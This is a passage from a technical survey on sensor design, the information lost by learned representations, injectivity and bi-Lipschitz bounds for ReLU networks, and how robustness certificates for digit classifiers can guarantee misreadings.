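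Testing a plan also requires a finite model of the world. The program applies $h$ to both the plan and the model, removes ambiguity in the same way, and searches all pairs of plan state and world state that can occur together. The plan fails if it has no response to a reading the world can produce, or if it includes an action the world does not allow at that point. It also fails if it can loop forever, get stuck, or stop outside the goal. If the search covers every pair and finds none of these faults, the plan still works.

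Saberifar and colleagues tested their software on the iRobot Create, a small vacuum-cleaning robot with one wall sensor and four cliff sensors. The robot had to follow a wall on its left without driving over a drop. They started with ideal distance readings and coarsened them in steps. They clipped the readings to the hardware's range, then reduced each sensor to one bit, then combined the five bits into one. The filter still worked after each of these steps. Only the final map, which made the reading constant, was destructive. One bit is therefore enough for this task, although an injectivity requirement would have forced the robot to keep all five distances.

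### Which sensors suffice

*Minimally sufficient structures for information-feedback policies* (Sakcak, Weinstein and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact condition for when a sensor suffices for a robot without memory, whose action depends only on the current reading. The sensor suffices exactly when at least one policy that assigns an action to each true state accomplishes the task and gives the same action to all states that share a reading. The robot can then look up the action from the reading. Conversely, any successful rule from readings to actions gives the same action to all states that share a reading. Choosing a suitable action may therefore require much less information than identifying the robot's state.

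*What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* (Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja, 2024) illustrates the difference with its running example, a line of five cells. The goal is the middle cell, and the robot starts in one of the other four with equal probability. Suppose every move succeeds. One sensor could report which side of the goal the robot is on, and another could report how far away the goal is. Each has two readings and provides exactly one bit about the starting position.

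With the side sensor, the robot walks straight to the goal in 1.5 steps on average. With the distance sensor, no fixed choice of action for each reading works, because the two cells next to the goal give the same reading but require opposite moves. Choosing the direction by a fair coin flip at every step takes 5 steps on average. A robot with memory can move right and turn round if the distance has not fallen, which takes 2.25 steps on average. The two sensors would either both pass or both fail a mutual-information threshold. Whether either sensor is good enough also depends on how much the controller can remember.

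Konsta and colleagues treat this as a design problem. They ask whether an engineer, given a limit on the number of different readings, can assign readings to states so that the expected cost stays below a threshold. On a 3×3 grid with the goal in the bottom-right corner, two location sensors in the right-hand column work as well as full knowledge of the position. The robot goes down when it detects a sensor and right when it doesn't. If the sensors are instead in the middle of the top row and the top-right corner, the robot needs half a step more on average.

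The design problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can solve every instance. It is NP-complete if the controller has no memory and never randomises. If the controller has no memory but may randomise, the problem is in PSPACE, meaning that an algorithm can solve it using space that grows polynomially with the size of the instance.

Finding the coarsest non-destructive sensor for a given filter is also hard. Saberifar and colleagues prove this by translating graph colouring into sensor design. Each vertex of the graph becomes a reading, and each edge becomes a situation in which the filter must respond differently to the two readings it connects. The smallest number of readings that still works then equals the smallest number of colours needed to keep neighbouring vertices different. With $n$ original readings, merging none of them gives a result within a factor $n$ of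 the best, but guaranteeing a factor of $n^{1-\epsilon}$ is NP-hard for any $\epsilon > 0$.

Solvers have nevertheless become much faster. *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (Zvizdenco, Bosquetti and colleagues, 2026) reports improvements of three orders of magnitude in instance size and five in running time for the decidable versions of the design problem. But size is a poor guide to difficulty. With randomised strategies, one of the improved solvers settled a 400-cell grid in about 31 seconds, but did not finish a seven-state maze within its three-minute limit when the permitted cost was twice the optimum.

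Zhang and Shell (2020), in *Abstractions for computing all robotic sensors that suffice to solve a planning problem*, set out to list every sensor for which some successful plan exists. They describe a sensor by the groups of observations that can produce each of its readings, and let the groups overlap to allow for noise. Their program builds a tree of everything the robot could believe about its state, then works backwards from the goal to find the groups that still permit success. A sensor that works will still work after losing some of its possible readings, as long as every observation still produces at least one, so the program only has to store the largest collections of groups.

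For a robot looking for a charging station in a small office, with 22 world states and 11 observations, the program returned 767 of the 2,047 possible groups of observations. Any selection of these groups that covers all 11 observations is a sufficient sensor. Some selections correspond to familiar devices such as GPS or a contact sensor, and others to no known hardware. In another example, where a robot on a circular track measures angles with a timer, allowing for noise in the timer raised the number of sensor maps from 2,183 to 235,807. Zhang and Shell acknowledge that their algorithms only handle small problems.

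### Computing the information gap exactly

Most of these methods return a yes or a no. In October 2026, Li and Shen gave a way to calculate how much a finite representation costs the best possible controller. It needs a list of $n$ states with weights $\mu_i$ that add up to 1, a list of $m$ actions, and a table in which $L_{ij}$ is the loss from taking action $j$ in state $i$. Let $C_r$ be the group of states that share the $r$-th representation. Then

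$$R_{\text{full}} = \sum_i \mu_i \min_j L_{ij}, \qquad R_Z = \sum_r \min_j \sum_{i \in C_r} \mu_i L_{ij},$$

and the information gap is $R_Z - R_{\text{full}}$. The two formulas differ only in where the minimum stands. With full information the controller picks the best action for each state, and with the representation it picks the best action for each group. The calculation involves no training, so a badly fitted controller cannot distort the result.

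Li and Shen illustrate this with two requests to SmolLM2, a small language model. A controller that sees only two on/off features of the model's internal activity, plus the policy that governs the request, receives the same input for both. It has to choose whether the model should ask for clarification, decline or assist. Human raters scored the resulting responses:

| Request | Ask | Decline | Assist |
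|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment, accessible meeting and referral | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0.000 |
| Fabricated supporting documents | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| Average | 0.425 | 0.3125 | 0.400 |

With full information, the controller assists with one request and declines the other, for an average loss of 0.05. If it must treat them alike, its best option is to decline both, for an average loss of 0.3125. The gap for this pair is therefore 0.2625.

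A real controller usually does worse than $R_Z$. Let $R_{\mathcal D}$ be the lowest loss within the family of rules that the engineers allow, and $R_{\hat\delta}$ the loss of the rule they actually fitted. The total excess splits into

$$R_{\hat\delta} - R_{\text{full}} = \underbrace{R_Z - R_{\text{full}}}_{\text{information gap}} + \underbrace{R_{\mathcal D} - R_Z}_{\text{rule-family gap}} + \underbrace{R_{\hat\delta} - R_{\mathcal D}}_{\text{fitting gap}}.$$

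Li and Shen call the middle term the accessibility gap. In a test with 16 on/off features from another language model, Qwen2.5, the information gap was 0.060, the rule-family gap 0.047 and the fitting gap 0.022. The allowed rules were affine, meaning they computed the probability of each action as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Adding products of two features to the rules cut the rule-family gap from 0.047 to 0.007, and a full lookup table removed it. Increasing the fitting sample from 16 states to all 144 reduced the average fitting gap from 0.130 to zero. Neither richer rules nor a larger sample affects the information gap, which made up a little under half of the original excess and could be reduced only by a different representation.

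### Why comparing pairs can miss a conflict

In the three-state example from Li and Shen, all three states share a representation, and the actions have these losses:

| Action | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Decline | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Assist | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Any two of the states $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ share a best action. Asking is best for $u_1$ and $u_2$, assisting for $u_1$ and $u_3$, and declining for $u_2$ and $u_3$. But every action is wrong for one of the three states.

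Randomising helps, but it cannot bring the controller's regret, meaning its expected loss above the best available, below 1/3 in all three states. If the controller asks, declines and assists with probabilities $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$, its regret is $q_2$ in state $u_1$, $q_3$ in $u_2$ and $q_1$ in $u_3$. These add up to 1, so at least one is 1/3 or more. Choosing each action with probability 1/3 gives a regret of exactly 1/3 in every state.

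A two-copy query can miss this conflict. A verifier that searches for two states with the same representation but no best action in common finds none here and returns UNSAT. A stricter query for two merged states whose losses differ at all would flag these three states, but it would also reject harmless merges, such as $u_1$ with $u_2$ alone. An exact check has to compare more than two states at once.

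Li and Shen define a minimal conflict as a group of states that have no acceptable action in common, but would have one if any single state were left out. They prove that such a group contains at most $m$ states, where $m$ is the number of actions. The argument is short when only the best action is acceptable. If no action is best for the whole group, each action is wrong for at least one state. Picking one such state for each action gives at most $m$ states that already conflict.

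When the controller may randomise and some regret is tolerable, the proof relies on Helly's theorem. By this theorem, if every $d+1$ sets in a finite collection of convex sets in $d$ dimensions share a point, then all the sets do. The possible probabilities over $m$ actions form an $(m-1)$-dimensional space, and the acceptable ones for each state form a convex set within it, so checking $m$ states at a time is enough. No smaller number works in general, because for every $m$ there is a loss table with a minimal conflict of exactly $m$ states.

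Checking pairs is therefore sufficient for a controller that only chooses between braking and driving on. With three actions, an exact query may need three copies of the encoder. If each copy has 20 undecided ReLUs, three copies have up to $2^{60}$ sign patterns, or about a quintillion, compared with about a trillion for two.

Checking pairs of states is also enough if every state has exactly one best action and the tolerated regret is less than half the smallest penalty for choosing another. Checking pairs can fail when the tolerated regret is exactly half that penalty. Suppose each of three states has its own best action, with loss 0, and every other action has loss 1. For any two states, a coin flip between their best actions keeps the expected regret at 1/2, but for all three the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 2/3.

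### An audit of language-model features

Li and Shen's main experiment used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct a language model's internal activity from a small number of active features. They tested 96 synthetic requests to SmolLM2, with the same three actions as before. The controller received two selected on/off features and the text of the relevant policy. On a loss scale from 0 to 1, the information gap on the human ratings was 0.1166 with one autoencoder and 0.1082 with another that started from different random values.

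The obstacle was that the selected features grouped the requests badly, not that there were too few features. Two on/off features can produce four different outputs, and Li and Shen calculated that three outputs would be enough to give each of the 96 requests its best action, even without the policy text.

These features describe how a language model processes text rather than sensor data, so they are not perception networks. The audit covers only the recorded states and their ratings, so it does not bound the loss on new requests, and errors in the ratings can shift the calculated gap. The three-state conflict is a constructed example, and the one candidate that Li and Shen found in natural-language data disappeared when they repeated the test.

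Running the same audit on recorded camera images would be less informative. A typical encoder outputs decimal numbers, so almost every recorded image would have its own representation and be alone in its group. The gap would then be zero even if the encoder merges many images outside the recording. Rounding the outputs produces larger groups, but a gap that appears after rounding may come from the rounding itself. Listing every possible image is also impractical. A digital camera has finitely many readings, but even a 100-pixel greyscale image with 256 brightness levels per pixel has more than $10^{240}$ possible values, so a guarantee that covers all of them has to come from the structure of the network.

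## A single ReLU layer

A single ReLU layer is about the smallest learned encoder, and injectivity is the strictest requirement for it. The layer computes $E(x) = \max(0, Wx+b)$, where $W$ is a matrix of learned weights and $b$ is a list of constants. Each row of $W$ belongs to one neuron, which is active at $x$ if its entry of $Wx+b$ is positive. The points where an entry is exactly 0 divide the input space into the layer's linear regions, and the same neurons are active throughout each region.

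*Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2020) shows that a ReLU layer without constants is injective on all of $n$-dimensional space exactly when the active rows in every region include $n$ linearly independent rows.

If the active rows in some region have less than full rank, some direction is orthogonal to all of them, and a small step in that direction leaves the output unchanged. Conversely, two inputs with the same output lie in the same region (counting its border), where the layer is linear. If the active rows there have full rank, the two inputs must be equal.

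### Two inputs, two neurons or four

Let $e_1 = (1,0)$ and $e_2 = (0,1)$. A layer with these two rows keeps the positive part of each coordinate. Adding the rows $-e_1$ and $-e_2$ keeps the negative parts as well.

| Region | Active in the two-row layer | Rank | Active in the four-row layer | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1>0,\ x_2>0$ | $e_1, e_2$ | 2 | $e_1, e_2$ | 2 |
| $x_1<0,\ x_2>0$ | $e_2$ | 1 | $-e_1, e_2$ | 2 |
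| $x_1>0,\ x_2<0$ | $e_1$ | 1 | $e_1, -e_2$ | 2 |
| $x_1<0,\ x_2<0$ | none | 0 | $-e_1, -e_2$ | 2 |

The two-row layer fails in three regions. For example, it maps both $(-1, 3)$ and $(-2, 3)$ to $(0, 3)$. The four-row layer passes, and subtracting its second output from its first recovers $x_1$. The earlier two-neuron encoder has rows $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Only one row is active in each region, so the encoder has rank 1 everywhere and fails.

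A layer without constants needs at least $2n$ neurons for $n$ inputs, so three rows are never enough in two dimensions. A neuron that is active at $x$ is inactive at $-x$, so away from the borders the layer needs $n$ active neurons at $x$ and $n$ different ones at $-x$. If it has exactly $2n$ neurons, the rows must come in pairs that point in opposite directions, as in the example. Layers with random weights need more neurons. Puthawala and colleagues show that when the weights are independent Gaussian numbers and the layer is large, it almost certainly fails with up to 3.3 times as many neurons as inputs, and almost certainly passes with 10.5 times as many.

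All this assumes the input can be any list of real numbers. Pixel values are never negative, and the two-row layer loses no information on positive inputs.

Puthawala and colleagues claimed that a layer with constants can be tested for injectivity by discarding every neuron whose constant is negative and ignoring the remaining constants. Froese, Grillo and Skutella give a counterexample in *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*. The layer $(\max(0, x-1), \max(0, 1-x))$ is injective on the line, but the simplification leaves only $\max(0,-x)$, which is 0 for every positive $x$. They also prove that the rank criterion is still correct for any constants, as long as the constants are included when drawing the regions.

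### Why the check is hard

The criterion must hold in every region, and there can be a great many. Checking it is coNP-complete (Froese, Grillo and Skutella), so no algorithm can decide every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Given a region where the criterion fails, however, the failure is easy to confirm by computing the rank of that region's active rows.

The paper's proof translates a question about directed graphs into a question about a layer. The graph question is whether deleting some arrows can split the graph into separate pieces, with no directed cycle among the deleted arrows. The paper shows that this question is NP-hard by translating a known colouring problem into it.

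The layer's inputs are the heights of the graph's nodes, except for one node whose height is fixed at 0. Each arrow from node $i$ to node $j$ becomes a neuron that computes $\max(0, x_i - x_j)$, where $x_i$ is the height of node $i$. The neuron is inactive if the arrow points uphill. Arrows that all point uphill cannot form a cycle, because the height would have to rise at every arrow and still return to its starting value. Conversely, for any set of arrows without a cycle, some choice of heights makes all of them point uphill.

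The active neurons give the height differences along the remaining arrows. If those arrows still connect every node to the fixed one, adding the differences along a path recovers every height. Otherwise, some piece of the graph does not contain the fixed node, and raising every node in that piece by the same small amount changes no output. The layer therefore loses information exactly when deleting a cycle-free set of arrows can disconnect the graph.

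Both layers in the table are examples. The rows $e_1$ and $e_2$ correspond to one arrow from each of two nodes to the fixed node, and deleting both arrows disconnects the graph. The rows $-e_1$ and $-e_2$ add the two return arrows. Each arrow forms a cycle with its return arrow, so at most one arrow in each pair can be deleted, and the graph stays connected.

### Searching for a blind region

The problem is hard in general but tractable for layers with few inputs. Froese, Grillo and Skutella also give an algorithm whose running time is at most on the order of $(d+1)^d$ times a polynomial in the layer's size, where $d$ is the number of inputs. The algorithm is easiest to describe without constants.

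The program first checks whether $W$ has rank $d$ and whether some input switches off every neuron. It then keeps a list of rows it assumes are active, starting with one. It uses linear programming to look for an input that keeps the listed rows active and switches off every row that isn't a linear combination of them. If the list has fewer than $d$ independent rows and such an input exists, the layer is not injective.

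If no such input exists, every input that activates the listed rows also activates at least one row in a new direction. Linear programming duality gives a set of at most $d+1$ of these new rows such that each of those inputs activates at least one row in the set. The program tries adding each row in the set to the list in turn. Every addition raises the rank by one, so the search goes at most $d$ levels deep, with at most $d+1$ branches at each node.

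For $d = 5$ the bound is $6^5 = 7{,}776$ branches, far fewer than the roughly 83 billion regions that a layer with five inputs, 1,000 neurons and no constants can have. For $d = 20$ the bound is $21^{20}$, or about $2.8 \times 10^{26}$, which would take almost nine billion years at a billion branches per second. (With 20 inputs and fewer than 88 neurons, trying every sign pattern has a smaller bound.) A greyscale image of 10 by 10 pixels has $d = 100$, and the bound exceeds $10^{200}$. These are worst-case limits rather than measured running times, and the algorithm may find a blind region at once if the layer has one, but it gives no useful assurance for images.

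Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that the favorable result for small $d$ does not extend beyond one ReLU layer. With two or more ReLU layers, under standard assumptions, the running time of any algorithm must include the size of the network raised to a power that grows with $d$, the number of inputs.

### From one layer to many

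A network is injective if every layer is, because different inputs then stay different through each layer. One could therefore check the layers separately, which is easier than checking the whole network at once.

A network can be injective even if one of its later layers is not, because a later layer only has to keep apart the outputs that earlier layers can produce. Puthawala and colleagues give the example of an injective ReLU layer followed by a second one whose weight matrix is the identity. On its own, the second layer fails in the same way as the two-row layer above. In this network, it receives only nonnegative numbers and passes them on unchanged, so the network loses no information, but a layer-by-layer check would still reject it.

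Requiring every layer to be injective would also make networks far too wide. If each layer must at least double the dimension, ten layers turn 20 inputs into at least 20,480 outputs. Puthawala and colleagues show that a network as a whole needs only about twice as many outputs as inputs to be injective, and that injective networks with $2n+1$ outputs can approximate any network with the same number of outputs on a bounded set of $n$-dimensional inputs.

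### Is injectivity worth proving?

Injectivity is mostly the wrong property for perception, because it keeps all distinct inputs distinct and a useful encoder has to merge some of them. An injective ReLU layer also needs at least twice as many outputs as inputs, so it cannot shorten the representation.

Injectivity is also too weak, because it doesn't guarantee a useful minimum distance between representations. The rank test has the same weakness. The four-row layer still passes the test if we multiply its last two rows by 0.001, but the inputs $(0, 0.2)$ and $(0, 0.4)$ then give representations that differ by only 0.0002, and rounding to three decimal places makes them identical.

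For a single layer, there is a good estimate of this danger. Let $\sigma$ be the smallest singular value of the active rows over all regions, meaning the smallest factor by which those rows can shrink a difference between inputs. Freeman and Haider (2025), in *Optimal lower Lipschitz bounds for ReLU layers, saturation, and phase retrieval*, prove that every injective ReLU layer satisfies

$$\|E(x) - E(x')\| \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\,\|x - x'\|,$$

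and that the constant can never be better than $\sigma$. The proof looks at the midpoint between $x$ and $x'$. A neuron that is active there must be active at one end or both. If it is active at both, its output changes by as much as its sum does, and if at only one, by at least half as much. The rows active at the midpoint have full rank, so together they detect the difference.

An earlier bound by Puthawala and colleagues had $1/\sqrt{2m}$ in place of $1/2$, where $m$ is the number of neurons. For 1,000 neurons that is about $1/45$, so the new bound is about 22 times stronger. For the original four-row layer, $\sigma = 1$ and the exact constant is $1/\sqrt{2}$. The inputs $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ are 2 apart, and their representations are $\sqrt{2}$ apart. The bounds multiply in a deep network, so ten layers with a bound of $1/\sqrt{2}$ each have a combined bound of only $1/32$.

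Even well-separated representations may be of little use to a later component. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied attempts to explain a network by translating its internal states into the steps of a known algorithm. They prove that if the internal states keep all inputs distinct, then under mild further assumptions a powerful enough translation exists for any algorithm. In one experiment, they perfectly matched language models with random, untrained weights to an algorithm for identifying who receives something in a sentence. The untrained models had kept the words distinct, and the translation did the remaining computation. An injectivity proof for an encoder would likewise leave all the difficult computation to the controller.

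### Building the guarantee in

Instead of training a network and then trying to verify it, one can restrict training to networks that have a lower distance bound by design. A bi-Lipschitz network satisfies

$$\mu\,\|x-x'\| \;\le\; \|E(x)-E(x')\| \;\le\; \nu\,\|x-x'\|$$

for all inputs, with known $\mu > 0$ and $\nu$. No two-copy query is needed. If images of obstacles at least a metre apart in distance always differ by at least $r$ as lists of pixels, their representations differ by at least $\mu r$, which is a separation property. The weak point is $r$, which may be tiny for a distant obstacle that covers only a few pixels.

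The simplest design is a residual layer $F(x) = x + H(x)$, where $H$ changes by at most $c < 1$ per unit change in input. $F$ can then shrink or stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a fraction $c$, so $\mu = 1 - c$ and $\nu = 1 + c$. With $c = 0.9$, one layer guarantees $\mu = 0.1$, but ten layers guarantee only $\mu = 10^{-10}$. This matters in practice. Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester (2024) point out in *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks* that networks that are invertible on paper can become impossible to invert in ordinary computer arithmetic.

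BiLipNet lets the engineer choose the bounds in advance. It alternates residual layers $\mu_k x + H_k(x)$ with orthogonal layers, which rotate or reflect their input and so preserve every distance. A formula converts freely adjustable numbers into weights that always satisfy the bounds, so ordinary training cannot violate them. For an overall $\mu$ of 0.1 across ten residual layers, each needs a $\mu_k$ of about 0.79. *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* (2025) extends two-sided bounds to networks that process sequences, where the bounds compare the distance between two whole input signals with the distance between their output signals.

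The guarantee has drawbacks. A BiLipNet has as many outputs as inputs, so it doesn't compress, and Wang and colleagues estimate that it has about 1.5 times as many parameters as a comparable earlier design. The bounds also limit what it can compute. With $\nu = 10$, an output needs an input interval of at least 0.1 to rise by 1, so the network can only approximate a sudden step. With $\mu = 0.1$, its output must change whenever its input does, so it can't ignore the lighting. Other designs have other limits. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) shows that its network can represent bi-Lipschitz functions that are derivatives of another function, a class that excludes even a 30-degree rotation of the plane.

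Compression becomes possible again if the inputs fill only a small part of the space. For instance, the images a camera records while moving through one scene form a thin curved surface, or manifold, among all possible pixel combinations. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train encoders for this case in *Bi-Lipschitz Autoencoder With Injectivity Guarantee*. Preserving all distances along a 10-dimensional manifold could take more than 50 output dimensions, because the number needed grows with the square of the manifold's dimension. If distances may stretch and shrink within fixed factors, the number grows only linearly.

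During training, the method penalises pairs of examples that are far apart on the manifold but whose representations are too close. An encoder could avoid this penalty by multiplying all its outputs by a large number, so a second penalty discourages stretching. In a small test, encoders compressed 20 points on a V-shaped curve to one number each. Ordinary autoencoders, which learn to compress data and reconstruct it, gave overlapping representations to the two arms of the V, even with 256 neurons per hidden layer. The new method kept the arms apart with 16 neurons per layer.

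The penalties apply to pairs of training examples and use distances estimated from those examples, so they are not a proof about the trained network, despite the paper's title. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that an encoder can give every example a different representation while the neighbourhoods around two of them still overlap.

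## Digit classifiers proved robust

In some cases, a robustness proof not only fails to detect information loss but implies it. The proof guarantees that a classifier's label stays constant within a distance $r$ of a recorded image. If the correct label changes within that distance, the classifier provably fails to register the change.

Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's label for image $x$, and $o(x)$ the label a careful person would give. Suppose the classifier labels $x_0$ correctly and a verifier has proved that

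$$f(x) = f(x_0) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ with } \|x - x_0\| \le r.$$

Suppose also that some image $x^*$ in the ball shows a different digit. Then

$$f(x^*) = f(x_0) = o(x_0) \ne o(x^*),$$

so the proof guarantees an error at $x^*$. A classifier that is right everywhere cannot pass the test at any radius that reaches an image with a different correct label.

For a one-dimensional example, let $x$ be a sensor reading between 0 and 1, with "high" the correct label from 0.5 upwards and "low" the correct label below that. The recorded data contain only the readings 0.2 and 0.9. Two classifiers switch from "low" to "high" at different points:

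| Switches at | Correct on recorded readings | Provably robust at $r = 0.34$ | Wrong on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | nothing |
| 0.55 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0.50 to 0.55 |

The ball around 0.2 extends to 0.54. The correct classifier changes its label inside that ball and fails the robustness check, while the other one passes but mislabels 0.52 as "low". Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly with a proof of robustness, so an engineer who chose by it would pick the wrong classifier.

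If a later component receives only the label, it cannot distinguish 0.2 from 0.52, so the two values are a collision. The proof covers only the final output, so an earlier layer may still represent them differently.

### Excessive invariance

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) named this kind of failure in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. An input $x^*$ is an invariance-based adversarial example if it lies in the same fiber as $x$ at a chosen layer but has a different correct label, which makes the pair a collision. In the better-known kind of adversarial example, the correct label stays the same but the prediction changes. A network is excessively invariant if it ignores changes that matter to the task.

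To find such pairs, Jacobsen and colleagues trained invertible networks, which have as many outputs as inputs and can run backwards. For handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, the classifier used ten of the outputs, one score per digit, and ignored the rest. The researchers combined the ten scores from one image with the ignored outputs from another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the first one's scores. The attack also worked on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where the invertible network's error rate of 29.5% was close to that of standard networks. A slower, approximate version produced the same failures in an ordinary network, ResNet152.

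The invertible network's full output kept all the information in its input. The classifier lost information only because it used ten of the output numbers as scores and discarded the rest. A separate classifier trained on the discarded numbers misclassified 0.34% of the digits, slightly fewer than the 0.39% misclassified from the scores.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the standard training objective, cross-entropy. With $y$ for the label, $z_s$ for the scores and $z_n$ for the ignored outputs, an invertible network satisfies

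$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n \mid z_s) = I(y;z_n) + I(y;z_s \mid z_n).$$

Cross-entropy only encourages a high $I(y;z_s)$. Once the scores predict the label on the training data, the loss does not reward using further evidence about the digit. The new objective therefore adds a second classifier that is trained to predict the label from $z_n$, and trains the network to make it fail. If $z_n$ ends up with no information about the label, the scores provably keep everything the image reveals about it. This holds even after a shift in the data, provided that the shift does not make $z_n$ more informative and that the scores do not become more informative when combined with $z_n$.

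The researchers also built two harder tests. In one, the position of a single added pixel revealed the digit during training, and the test images lacked that pixel. In the other, each digit had its own background texture during training, and the test images had random textures. The error rates were:

| Test | ResNet, standard objective | Invertible, standard objective | Invertible, new objective |
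|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits | – | 0.39% | 0.38% |
| Digit read from ignored outputs | – | 0.34% | 27.7% |
| Revealing pixel removed | 73.8% | 57.1% | 34.7% |
| Textures randomised | 87.8% | 73.7% | 60.0% |

The new objective helped a good deal but did not meet the theorem's condition. Predictions of the digit from the ignored outputs were wrong 27.7% of the time, compared with 90% for random guessing. By Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to information, those outputs still carried at least about 1.6 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify a digit.

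### Changing the digit inside the ball

Jacobsen and colleagues put no limit on how much an image could change, so their examples do not contradict any robustness proof. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for collisions within the size limits on image changes that robust classifiers were supposed to handle. They measured changes to MNIST images by the number of altered pixels and, separately, by the largest change to any pixel, $\varepsilon$, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

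Their program started from a test image and searched the training set for a similar image of a different digit, allowing small rotations, shifts, shears and resizing. For the pixel-count version, it grouped the differing pixels into clusters and kept only the clusters needed to change the digit. Successful examples changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. For the other version, it blended the original towards the second image as far as $\varepsilon$ allowed. One author also altered 50 random test digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

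Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the judges agreed on the same new digit.

| Alteration | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pixel count, automatic | 55% |
| $\varepsilon = 0.3$, automatic | 21% |
| $\varepsilon = 0.3$, by hand | 26% |
| $\varepsilon = 0.4$, automatic | 37% |
| $\varepsilon = 0.4$, by hand | 88% |

Next, Tramèr and colleagues ran existing classifiers on the automatically altered images that people now read as a different digit. Two of the classifiers had gone through adversarial training, which trains a network on the most damaging alterations an attack can find. ABS and Binary-ABS compare an image with learned models of each digit, and the sparse defence targets changes to a few pixels. The table gives each classifier's agreement with the human labels:

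| Classifier | Pixel count | $\varepsilon = 0.3$ | $\varepsilon = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarial training, straight-line distance 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Sparse defence | 38% | 19% | 27% |

Every defended classifier did worse than the undefended one. The network trained at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ kept the original label on 92% of test images under a standard attack of that size, which counts as success on the usual benchmark. It never agreed with people on the images whose digit had changed. Some of the other entries involve larger or different changes than those the defence was built for. In another experiment, with training radii from 0 to 0.4, agreement with people fell as the radius grew. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 were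 more vulnerable than an undefended one.

The clearest case is a 2019 network by Zhang and colleagues, which had a proven accuracy of at least 87% at $\varepsilon = 0.4$. On the 100 automatically altered images, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's on only 63%. On the 50 handmade images, its labels matched people's on 12%, about what random guessing among ten digits would give.

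People had changed their label on 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the handmade ones, so a classifier that always repeated the original label would score about 63% and 12%. The proof guarantees that the network repeats the original label for most test images, so it was not guessing. If 87% of test digits have a certificate and 88% can become another digit within the same radius, at least 75% must be in both groups. For those digits, the certificate covers an image that the network is certain to misread. The 88% comes from only 50 images, but they were a random sample.

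An $\varepsilon$ of 0.4 is too much because a white stroke can fade to 0.6 while the black background rises to 0.4. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, every image can become the same uniform grey, so no classifier can be robust on two different digits.

Ordinary accuracy did not reveal the problem because MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up, and none looks like the altered images. A network can therefore classify them correctly using features that predict the label in the dataset but do not define it. For example, Tramèr and colleagues found that the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good predictor of the digit 8 in MNIST, even after changes of 0.4. Adding small rotations and shifts during training made such shortcuts harder to use and improved agreement with people, but networks trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended one.

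### Choosing a radius that fits the task

Defenders of robustness can reply that the idea is sound and only the radius was wrong. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the distance measure and radius are part of the specification. Engineers can therefore choose better ones.

In the sensor example, a single radius of 0.29 is safe because neither ball reaches 0.5. But both classifiers now pass, so the test does not distinguish the correct one from the faulty one. With separate radii of 0.29 around 0.2 and 0.39 around 0.9, the correct classifier passes and the faulty one fails because it labels 0.52 as "low". However, choosing these radii required knowing that the correct label changes at 0.5. Some training methods pick a radius for each example, but the max-margin method described in *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025) picks the one that maximises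 the example's margin, which does not establish where the correct label changes.

A better distance measure has the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task. Given an aligned distance, one labelled example per class is enough to classify every input by its nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance if we set the distance to 0 within a class and 1 between classes. The result rules out a perfect general-purpose distance, but not a useful partial one. Engineers can certify particular changes they know to be harmless, such as rotating a digit by up to 20 degrees, although extending that proof to 180 degrees would force 6 and 9 to share a label.

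Conventional radii are not always safe either. The standard radius for the small photographs in CIFAR-10 is 8/255, far below 0.4. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked their best network at this radius, and it misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 then judged the altered images. By their criteria, the original class was no longer recognisable in 727. In 39% of those, most of the human judges saw the same wrong class as the network. For these images, nearly 3% of the test set, a certificate at the standard radius would guarantee a label that most of the judges rejected. This estimate is rough because it relies on three judges from one team.

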